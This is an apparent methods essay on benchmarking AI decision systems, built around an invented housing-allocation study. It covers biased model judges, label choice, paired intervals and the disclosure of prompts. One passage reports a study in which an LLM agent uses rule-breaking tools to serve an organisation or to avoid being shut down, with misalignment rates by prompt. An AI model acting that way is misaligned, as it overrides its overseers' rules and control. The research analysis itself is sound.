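A model may have an advantage on any test it has written. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. Each model ranked itself first when scores were averaged over four languages. The advantage shrank but remained when an independent program did the grading. The languages included Bemba and Aymara, in which models tend to write repetitive text, so the effect may be weaker for dilemmas in English.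 *Silencer* (2025) also found this kind of bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding. A housing team that asks a model to write its case files should therefore choose one that isn't in the comparison.

Using past decisions as labels favours the rule that people followed when they made them, as the VI-SPDAT's advantage in the study by Pokharel and colleagues illustrates. Suppose a second city repeats the invented housing study with 300 new cases and a new panel. The city already uses a points score, which agrees with the panel in 69% of cases, while the candidate system agrees in 78%. The two policies choose the same household in 207 cases (69%). Suppose also that the city's caseworkers followed the points score in 85% of these 300 cases, and that their departures from it were unrelated to the candidate's choices. With the caseworkers' decisions as labels, the points score gets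 85% and the candidate gets about 63% (0.69 × 0.85 + 0.31 × 0.15). The candidate now trails by 22 percentage points, after leading by nine with the panel's labels, even though neither policy's decisions have changed.

### When a model grades the answers

A simple program can score a choice between A and B. But researchers who want to compare the reasons or advice that policies produce often use a language model to grade them. This is risky if the grader, or a model like it, wrote some of the answers.

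In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but this probably reflects quality more than bias, because the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, so the low figure isn't clear evidence of modesty.

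For each answer, Ansari and colleagues therefore took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. About an eighth of this gap would arise because the other judges also rank their own answers higher, which pushes the others down. The bias was about the same when the judges had no scoring criteria. It fell by only 0.09 places when they could see who wrote each answer, so hiding names is a poor safeguard. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear which judges they would agree with.

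The judges also preferred longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. A candidate system that writes a page of explanation could therefore beat a baseline that writes two sentences, even if its reasons are no better.

Yes-or-no criteria don't prevent models from favoring their own answers when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so these mistakes were rare. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted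 scores by up to 10 points. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, were harder on their own answers than on other models' answers.

In the same study, a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Stopping models from grading their own answers isn't enough either, because they may also favour models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for this family preference in panels whose judges never grade themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares each judge's scores with those of an independent judge, such as a person, to separate bias from deserved high scores. For the housing study, the safest design is to score the choices with a program and have people grade the written reasons. If people can't grade all the reasons, the team can use model judges from developers that supplied none of the policies, and have people check a sample.

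### Judging people and allocating goods

A model can judge people much as humans do and still allocate a scarce good quite differently. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested this with stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the illness. They ran 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations in total. Each configuration answered each version of the story in ten separate sessions. The human answers came from an earlier study that used the same questions.

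In one set of questions, people and models rated from 1 to 5 whether patient B was responsible for the habit. People averaged 4.42 and the models 4.43. In a related set of stories, the researchers asked whether the kidney should go to patient A, patient B, or someone chosen at random.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

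Most of the models' other answers favored a random choice. The models also rated deciding by the patient's habits as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). The preference for a random choice persisted when the researchers reworded that option as flipping a coin and when they asked the allocation question on its own.

Researchers who scored only the responsibility ratings would conclude that the models think like people, while those who scored only the allocations would conclude the opposite. An average of the two scores would describe neither ability, so researchers should report them separately, with separate labels. In the housing study, a panel might in some cases name different households when asked "Which household is in greater need?" and "Which household should get the place?"

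The scoring method also affects how the policies compare. If the label is the majority's choice, patient A, a policy that always draws lots scores zero, and the rule "never give the kidney to the patient with the harmful habit" scores 100%. Llama 4 Scout would be the top model because it chose patient A almost every time. Comparing the shares of each answer would show that it was more extreme than people, about a third of whom didn't choose patient A. A housing study that allows only A or B would hide any preference for drawing lots, so the team could offer that option in a separate run.

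A model can differ from the human majority without being wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that habits should affect who gets treatment, and that the human participants were mostly Western and educated. Someone who believes that both patients deserve an equal chance would score most of the models highly. The scenario also affects the results. Models rarely chose to flip a coin in the study by Dickerson and colleagues, where the patients differed in several ways.

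### The full results in the invented study

The table gives the results for the second city in the invented housing study. The criteria prompt includes a sentence stating the panel's criteria, and the bare prompt omits it. Both use the same frontier model. The labels are the panel's votes, and the candidate matches them in 234 of the 300 cases (78%). The intervals come from the paired formula, except for the random policy, whose score is its expected value.

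| Baseline | Score | Only candidate right | Only baseline right | Candidate's lead in points (95% interval) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | – | – | 28 (23.3 to 32.7) | 56% |
| Always the first household | 51% | 115 | 34 | 27 (19.6 to 34.4) | 55% |
| Incumbent points score | 69% | 60 | 33 | 9 (2.8 to 15.2) | 29% |
| Equal weights | 71% | 48 | 27 | 7 (1.4 to 12.6) | 24% |
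| Bare prompt | 72% | 36 | 18 | 6 (1.2 to 10.8) | 21% |
| Criteria prompt | 77% | 21 | 18 | 1 (−3.1 to 5.1) | 4% |

The developers could truthfully describe the same 234 correct decisions as "Our system cuts errors by more than half", "Our system makes 29% fewer errors than the city's current score" or "Our system outperforms a leading language model". They could base the last claim on the bare prompt and omit the criteria prompt. A fair abstract would report that the candidate agreed with the panel nine percentage points more often than the current score did, and that the study found no clear difference between the candidate and a frontier model given the same criteria.

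Adding one sentence of criteria to the bare prompt raised the frontier model's score from 216 cases to 231, three fewer than the candidate's 234. Most of the candidate's 18-case lead over the bare prompt could therefore be due to having the criteria. Its leads over the points score, equal weights and the bare prompt remain significant after a Holm correction, but its lead over the criteria prompt wasn't significant even before the correction.

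The one-point gap doesn't prove that the candidate and the criteria prompt are equally good. To show that, the researchers would have to decide in advance what range of gaps is too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that range. Chun and Elkins set the range at three points either way. In an extra test with immigration cases, emotional stories shifted the models' decisions by 0.8 points, which was statistically detectable but too small to count as important. The invented interval runs from −3.1 to 5.1, so it extends beyond the range at both ends. With the same gap and rate of disagreement, the city would need about 1,250 cases for the interval to fit.

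### What agreement leaves out

Two policies with nearly the same score can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the people affected. At a minimum, a study should report how often each policy repeats its own choice, how often it refuses, how it treats different groups, how serious its errors are, and what it costs. Here are invented figures for four of the policies:

| | Incumbent points score | Equal weights | Criteria prompt | Candidate |
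|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 69% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| Same choice on a second run | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Refusals at the first attempt | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement in 100 cases of a family against a household without children | 66% | 72% | 79% | 70% |
| Serious errors | 20 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Cost of 1,000 decisions | $0 | $0 | $10 | $90 |

Consistency matters in itself, since a household could reasonably object if its chances depended on which day the office ran the software. Measuring it also helps researchers interpret other changes. When Yao and colleagues simply repeated their close-call decisions, 14.7% changed. When they added a step in which a model checked the past cases first, 21.6% to 30.4% of decisions differed from the originals. Without the figure for simple repeats, they might have attributed the whole change to the new step.

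Overall rates can hide such changes. Suppose that adding a sad story to the housing files makes a model switch from household A to household B in ten cases and from B to A in ten others. The model still chooses A as often as before, although 20 households have gained a place and 20 others have lost one because of an irrelevant story. Chun and Elkins therefore report both the change in the approval rate and the share of individual decisions that flipped.

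In the invented table, the candidate does nine points worse than the criteria prompt when one household has children and the other doesn't. Its overall lead comes entirely from the other 200 cases. The researchers should also report which households the candidate's errors disadvantage. Suppose the panel gave the place to the family in 62 of these 100 cases, and the candidate did so in only 48. The candidate then passed over 22 families that the panel had chosen, and made the opposite error only eight times. The candidate alone was right in three cases and the criteria prompt alone in 12, which gives an exact p-value of 0.035. That is weak evidence if the researchers looked at many groups, so they should name the important groups before the run.

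The severity of an error should be defined in a way that doesn't depend on any of the policies. In the invented table, an error is serious if at least nine in ten panel members voted the other way. Passing over a household that nine in ten members chose is probably worse than disagreeing with a six-to-four majority. A hospital might measure severity by expected deaths instead.

### Showing trade-offs without a single score

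Combining all these measures into one number makes the ranking depend on the weights. Suppose the city subtracts one point for every error. The candidate beats the criteria prompt, with 66 errors against 69. If the city instead subtracts two points for each serious error and still one for any other, the candidate loses 78 points and the criteria prompt loses 74, so the ranking reverses. Readers also can't see what went into a total. For example, they can't tell from the total violations in the study by Mujtaba and colleagues whether an agent lied less or killed less.

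Researchers can instead publish the table and report the weight at which the ranking would change. Here, the candidate is ahead only if a serious error counts for less than about 1.4 ordinary ones. Readers can then choose their own weight, and most will probably choose a higher one.

Removing policies that nobody would have a reason to choose also helps. Equal weights does at least as well as the points score on all six measures and better on three, so the city could leave the points score out of its final choice, provided the differences hold up on new cases. The other three policies can't be ruled out this way, because the criteria prompt has the fewest serious errors, the candidate has the highest agreement, and equal weights is free and always repeats its choice.

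A housing office may also have limits that no advantage elsewhere can offset. For example, it might require fewer than ten serious errors in 300 cases, which would rule out the candidate and equal weights. The office should set such limits before it sees the results, so that it can't choose ones that favour the product it already prefers.

### Reading the pattern of wins and losses

The next table covers the patterns most likely to appear in a study of this kind. A win means the whole interval lies above zero, and a tie means it includes zero.

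| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate beats chance but only ties with the best plain rule | It uses the facts of each case | Whether it avoids serious errors that the rule makes |
| It beats the rules but ties with the criteria prompt | It does something that these rules can't, though an ordinary model may do the same | Cost, groups and serious errors |
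| It beats the bare prompt but not the criteria prompt | Knowing the criteria may explain the gain | The candidate's own model with the same criteria and no added machinery |
| It beats its own underlying model but loses to a newer one | The machinery helps the older model | The same machinery with the newer model inside |
| It beats the incumbent rule on the panel's votes but loses on past decisions | The panel and the caseworkers apply different standards | Why they differ, and which standard the office wants |
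| All the policies get similar scores | These cases don't separate the policies | The share of easy cases, and how often panel members agree with each other |
| It beats every baseline | It agrees with this panel more often than the alternatives do | New cases and a new panel, and any link between the labels and the candidate |

The second city's results fit the second and third rows. The office has reason to replace its points score but little reason to buy the candidate, because the criteria prompt agrees with the panel about as often, costs a ninth as much and makes fewer serious errors. The office would still need a procedure for the few cases in which the model refuses.

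Researchers should check a win over every baseline as carefully as a loss. If the developers used the panel's votes to adjust the candidate, or a similar model helped write the labels, the candidate could beat all the baselines without being better at the task. The best test is to have a second panel with no connection to the developers vote on new cases. If the lead shrinks from nine points to two, the candidate had probably learned the original panel's habits.

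When the candidate only ties with a plain rule, the office should usually choose the rule. In the first city's study, the candidate matched the panel's decision in 234 cases, and the longest-homeless rule matched it in 231. The rule costs nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. A household that loses can check the decision by comparing two numbers, and the council can debate the rule in public and change it. They can't use a language model's stated reasons in this way, because those reasons may not be what decided the case.

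The 95% interval for the candidate's lead over the rule runs from −3.4 to 5.4 points, so despite the tie, the office might be giving up as many as 16 better decisions in every 300 by keeping the rule. If that improvement would be worth paying for, the office should collect more cases before it buys anything. It should also look at the 45 cases in which only the rule or only the candidate agreed with the panel. If the rule passed over several people with severe health conditions whom nearly the whole panel chose, the office could add a line about health to the rule and test the new version on fresh cases.

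## Publishing the prompts, rules and settings

If a paper says only "we compared our system with a frontier model", readers can't tell whether the prompt included the criteria for the decision. In the first city's invented study, whether the candidate system beat the model depended only on whether the prompt included those criteria.

Without the prompt, readers also can't tell whether it named an ethical theory or allowed the model to refuse. A sentence such as "If you are unsure, say so instead of choosing" could cause refusals that readers who hadn't seen it would attribute to the model. The model may also have received fewer facts than the other policies. If the panel saw four facts about each household and a faulty template sent the model only three, readers would need the full text of a request to spot the mistake. The system prompt alone wouldn't be enough, because the facts usually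 come in the user prompt, the message that contains the individual case.

### Programming interfaces and chat products

Researchers can reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own program send requests with instructions they write. They can also use a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the provider usually puts its own instructions before the user's message. These may set the tone, tell the model how to handle sensitive subjects, or add details saved from earlier conversations. An instruction to stay neutral on contested questions, for example, could make the model refuse more of the housing cases.

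A chat product adds its own instructions to what the user types, so a researcher who publishes every word they typed has published only part of what the model received. The provider can change those instructions at any time without changing the model. Asking the chatbot to repeat them is unreliable, since it may decline or invent some.

A chat product can still be the right baseline for a claim about what caseworkers get when they paste a file into an app. The paper should name the product, the subscription plan and the dates, say whether memory and web search were on, and state that the provider's instructions are unknown. For most other claims an API is better, although the provider could add text there too, so researchers can vouch only for what they sent.

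Many papers don't report how they accessed the model. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 studies of language models in radiology and found that only 25.2% reported whether they had used an API. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of thousands of academic papers, counted any paper that named its model only as "ChatGPT" as using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, which could be badly wrong for a recent paper.

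### A disclosure record for the invented study

Here is part of what the first city's researchers might publish, starting with the code for the longest-homeless rule:

```
def choose(a, b, coin):
    for fact in ["months_homeless", "days_on_list"]:
        if a[fact] is None or b[fact] is None:
            continue
        if a[fact] > b[fact]:
            return "A"
        if b[fact] > a[fact]:
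            return "B"
    return coin
```

The code first compares months homeless. If the two households are equal, or if either field is blank (`None`), it compares days on the waiting list. If that doesn't settle the case, it uses a coin toss. The team tossed the coin once for every case in advance and saved the results, so anyone who runs the code on the same files will get the same 300 choices.

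The rest of the record covers the frontier model with the criteria prompt. All the entries are invented, including the model's name.

| Item | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "Decide which of two households has the greater need for one housing place, weighing months homeless, number of children, number of health conditions and days on the waiting list together. Answer A or B." |
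| User prompt | "Household A: {months} months homeless, {children} children, {conditions} health conditions, {days} days on the list." The same line follows for household B. |
| Model and access | frontier-model-2026-11-09, through the developer's API; all 300 answers came back under the same name |
| Dates | First run on 23 November 2026, second run on 24 November; the answer file has the time of each request |
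| Settings | Temperature not adjustable; reasoning effort "high", the default; tools off; output limit 4,000 tokens |
| Number of samples | One scored answer per case; the second run, which only measures consistency, changed 12 choices |
| Prompts tried and discarded | 20 versions in two working days, on 100 development cases; the archive has all 20 with their scores |
| Other prompts run on the test cases | Bare question 228, criteria and theory 231, criteria and worked cases 246 |
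| Answer parsing | The program removes spaces and full stops, then accepts "A", "B", "Household A" or "Household B" |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | No refusals; two unreadable answers, which count as errors |
| Exclusions | Six duplicate files, which the team removed from the original 306 before running any policy |
| Raw outputs | One line per case and run, with the full answer, the choice the program read from it, and the panel's vote |

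Readers need the entry on discarded prompts to judge how much effort the team put into the baseline, and whether the team picked the final prompt for its score on the test cases. This entry is the easiest to leave out, because the final prompt looks complete without it.

The raw outputs let readers recalculate the model's score of 240, repeat the paired comparison, or check the effect of treating the two unreadable answers differently. They remain useful after the developer withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which audited its own results, found that 10 of the 15 models it named were no longer available on 17 August 2026. It also rechecked seven of its claims and assumptions without needing new data, and judged only one still strongly supported.

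Some developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so researchers should record whether the reasoning they saved is complete. They should also put the files in a permanent archive. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found broken links to supporting material in nine of the software-engineering papers it checked.

### What papers disclose at present

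*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers from three leading conferences. Its figures aren't exactly comparable with those from the radiology review, because the two teams defined the items differently, but both show large gaps.

| Share of papers that report | Software engineering (Korn and colleagues) | Radiology (Suh and colleagues) |
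|---|---|---|
| Prompts word for word | 69.6% | 41.1% |
| The exact model version | 16.4% | 27.6% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 69.9% | 16.7% |

Another 32.9% of the radiology studies gave only examples or parts of their prompts, and 26.0% gave nothing. In software engineering, only 46.5% of the papers mentioned any attempt to refine the prompts. Readers can't tell whether the rest involved no refinement or just didn't report it.

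Researchers seem to be reporting settings more often. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* found settings reported in 31% of the papers from 2023 and 58% of those from 2025. These audits cover software and medicine, so reporting rates may differ in studies of ethical decisions.

Elkins and Chun disclose more than most in their recent paper on ethical decisions. They state that every model received a single message with no system message, so readers know the models weren't given a role or a theory in a separate instruction.

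The prompt in the paper's main text includes an instruction to think through the ethical considerations before deciding, but the template in the appendix omits that instruction and puts the decision before the reasoning. Asking for reasons first can change moral verdicts, so readers need to know which version the models received.

The paper also gives two conflicting rules for excluding models. According to the main text, the researchers dropped three of 26 models because more than 80% of their outputs were malformed. According to the appendix, they dropped models with fewer than 80% usable outputs. The three excluded models had 66%, 62% and 2% usable outputs, so the first rule would have removed only one of them. The paper then reports 39,975 decisions from the remaining 23 models. With 14 scenarios, four wordings and 30 repetitions, those models could have made at most 38,640 decisions,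 so the total probably includes answers from excluded models. These may just be mistakes in the write-up. The raw outputs would settle this, but the researchers promise to release them only on publication.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) print their prompts on ethical theories word for word in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They tested whether a language model acting as an agent would break rules to serve an organization or avoid being shut down. The agent had six tools, three of which broke the rules. They measured the misalignment rate, which is the share of runs that ended with a seriously harmful action. When the agent chose a rule-breaking tool, the simulated environment warned it but let it continue in one setting, and blocked the tool in the other.

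| Ethical framework in the prompt | Misalignment rate with warnings | Misalignment rate with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Deontological (follow the rules) | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue | 92.9% | 69.9% |

A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that utilitarian reasoning makes models dangerous, or the opposite if they saw only the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing costs and benefits favours obeying the rules when the environment blocks violations. The wording of their utilitarian prompt may also matter, because they instruct the agent to seek the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement", which comes close to permission to break rules.

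The prompts also help explain the 70.3% rate, which came from a condition where the agent's goal was to "unconditionally satisfy" one party's interests, even by bypassing restrictions. When the researchers replaced this with a softer goal, the rate fell to 44.2%, so some of what the paper calls misalignment is obedience to the prompt.

Even with this much disclosed, the paper doesn't explain why two conditions with matching descriptions had different misalignment rates. The rate was 90.8% in the blocking experiment when the environment only warned the agent, but 70.3% in the other experiment's baseline. Either the conditions differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe, or the results vary a great deal between repetitions. The 20-point gap is almost as large as the apparent effect of the utilitarian prompt, so the reversal is weak evidence about utilitarianism.

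### What reporting guidelines require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) gives medical researchers a detailed checklist. Researchers who follow it report the model's name and version, the settings, the date of the run for closed models, and how they handled missing data. They also report how they designed and selected their prompts and which data they used to develop them, but the checklist items don't explicitly require the prompts' exact wording. A team could therefore describe its design process at length, say that its code is unavailable, and still not publish the prompt.

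Suh and colleagues found full prompts in 51.6% of radiology studies from before the checklist appeared in July 2024 and in 30.3% of later ones. The review ended in December 2024, so many of the later studies must have been under way before July, and the drop doesn't show that the checklist failed.

Software engineering has stricter guidelines than research on human-computer interaction. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025, revised June 2026) separate what researchers must do from what they should do. Their guidelines cover model versions and configurations, prompts, and interaction logs. They also recommend an open model as a baseline and favour fuller disclosure of prompts, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. Under the guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research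 on human-computer interaction, authors can choose which prompts to publish according to how central each one is to their claims.

A baseline's prompt is always central, so even the looser standard would require researchers to publish it in a housing study. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, is closer to the housing example. It requires researchers to report the full prompts and templates. Under REFINE, a newer checklist, researchers should also report a history of the prompts with the main changes between versions.

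The history of how a prompt was refined is especially important in a comparison of policies. When Korn and colleagues surveyed 89 experienced conference reviewers, 68.5% called the exact prompts essential, but only 29.2% said the same of an account of how authors had refined them. Treating this account as optional may be reasonable for a paper that presents a tool, but not for one that claims to beat a baseline. A housing team should also publish how its rules handle ties, which the TRIPOD-LLM checklist doesn't specifically mention.

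### Objections to full disclosure

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to hold something back, but these reasons rarely apply to the whole record.

Publishing test cases can spoil them for later studies, because developers may train new models on them. Leech and colleagues list private benchmarks as a defence against this, but they also list undisclosed evaluation data among the practices that prevent others from checking results. As a compromise, a team can publish the prompts, the rules and some practice cases while keeping the 300 test cases private. Readers can then judge the instructions and try them on their own cases. They can't confirm the published scores or check whether the test cases were unusual, so the team should set a date for releasing the test cases. It can also add a canary string to the files, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter them out of training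 data if they choose to.

A vendor may say that its prompts are trade secrets. This can be true of the candidate system's prompts, but rarely of a baseline's prompt, which the researchers wrote for the comparison. The study can therefore publish every baseline in full without disclosing the candidate's prompts. The vendor should still say which criteria and facts the candidate uses, because readers otherwise can't judge whether the baselines had the same information. Full publication is harder when the baseline is the candidate's own model without its added components, because a fair version may need to reuse some of the secret instructions.

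A team that keeps a prompt secret can put the prompt's cryptographic hash in its registered plan. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. The team can later show the prompt to a journal editor, who recalculates the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

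The hash doesn't show that the prompt was fair or that the team used it. A dishonest team could also register ten prompts in ten places and reveal only the one that suited it, so the main plan should list exactly one hash for each secret prompt. The contents of a short file can be guessed from its hash. If the team published a separate hash for each panel vote, anyone could hash "A" and "B", compare the results and work out all 300 votes. Hashing the votes as one file, with a long random number added, prevents this.

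An independent auditor can read the secret prompt and report whether it includes the criteria, names a theory, allows refusals and passes on all the facts, none of which a hash can show. Rerunning some cases is a useful but rough test of whether the team used this prompt. The invented model changed 12 of its 300 choices on a second run, or about two in every 50, so two differences in 50 rerun cases would be normal, but ten would suggest that the prompt or the model had changed. This test would miss a few altered answers, so the auditor should also compare the published answers with the log of the original requests. Readers still have to trust the auditor, whom the vendor should neither choose nor pay directly.

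Confidential case files are a stronger reason for secrecy. Even without names, a family with four children, three health conditions and 120 days on the list may be easy for a neighbour or caseworker to recognize. But the researchers can usually publish the choices without the facts of each case. A file that gives only a random case number, each policy's choice and the panel's choice reveals very little about any household, yet readers can use it to recalculate every score and paired comparison. If a model gave reasons, the researchers should remove them from the public file because they may repeat details of the case.

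Synthetic cases, which researchers make up to resemble real ones, let readers rerun the policies. But they need their own panel votes, and they can easily differ from the real files in ways that affect the scores. Suppose all four facts favour the same household in 25% of the real cases, because needs tend to occur together. If the team generates each fact separately, they will all agree in only 12.5% of the synthetic cases. Most policies would score lower on the synthetic set, because it has fewer easy cases. The team should therefore run every policy on both sets and publish both scores. If the candidate's lead over a baseline is much larger on one set than on the other, the synthetic cases are a poor substitute.

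### Problems that disclosure doesn't solve

Publishing a prompt does not make it a good one. Wang and colleagues published a virtue prompt that tells the agent to embody "loyalty, reliability, and obedience" and to respond to the needs of whomever it serves. Many virtue ethicists would have started with honesty and justice. In scenarios that set loyalty to an organization against the rules, the instruction to be obedient pushes the agent towards breaking the rules. The 92.9% misalignment rate is therefore evidence about this prompt, but only weak evidence about virtue ethics. Because the wording is public, other researchers can write and test a better version, though this would not strengthen the published result.

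Readers may also miss a flaw that is visible in the published material. Leech and colleagues note that supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages, in reply to the view that complete reporting would cure most questionable practices. They also describe researchers who met a requirement to share code by uploading empty files.

Even an archive published in good faith may not let others reproduce a study's results. Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt by Angermeir and colleagues to reproduce 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and had published supporting material. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Before submitting a paper, a team can ask a colleague who didn't work on the study to rebuild its main table from the archive alone. The colleague should be able to run the rules and recalculate the scores from the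 saved answers without asking the team any questions.
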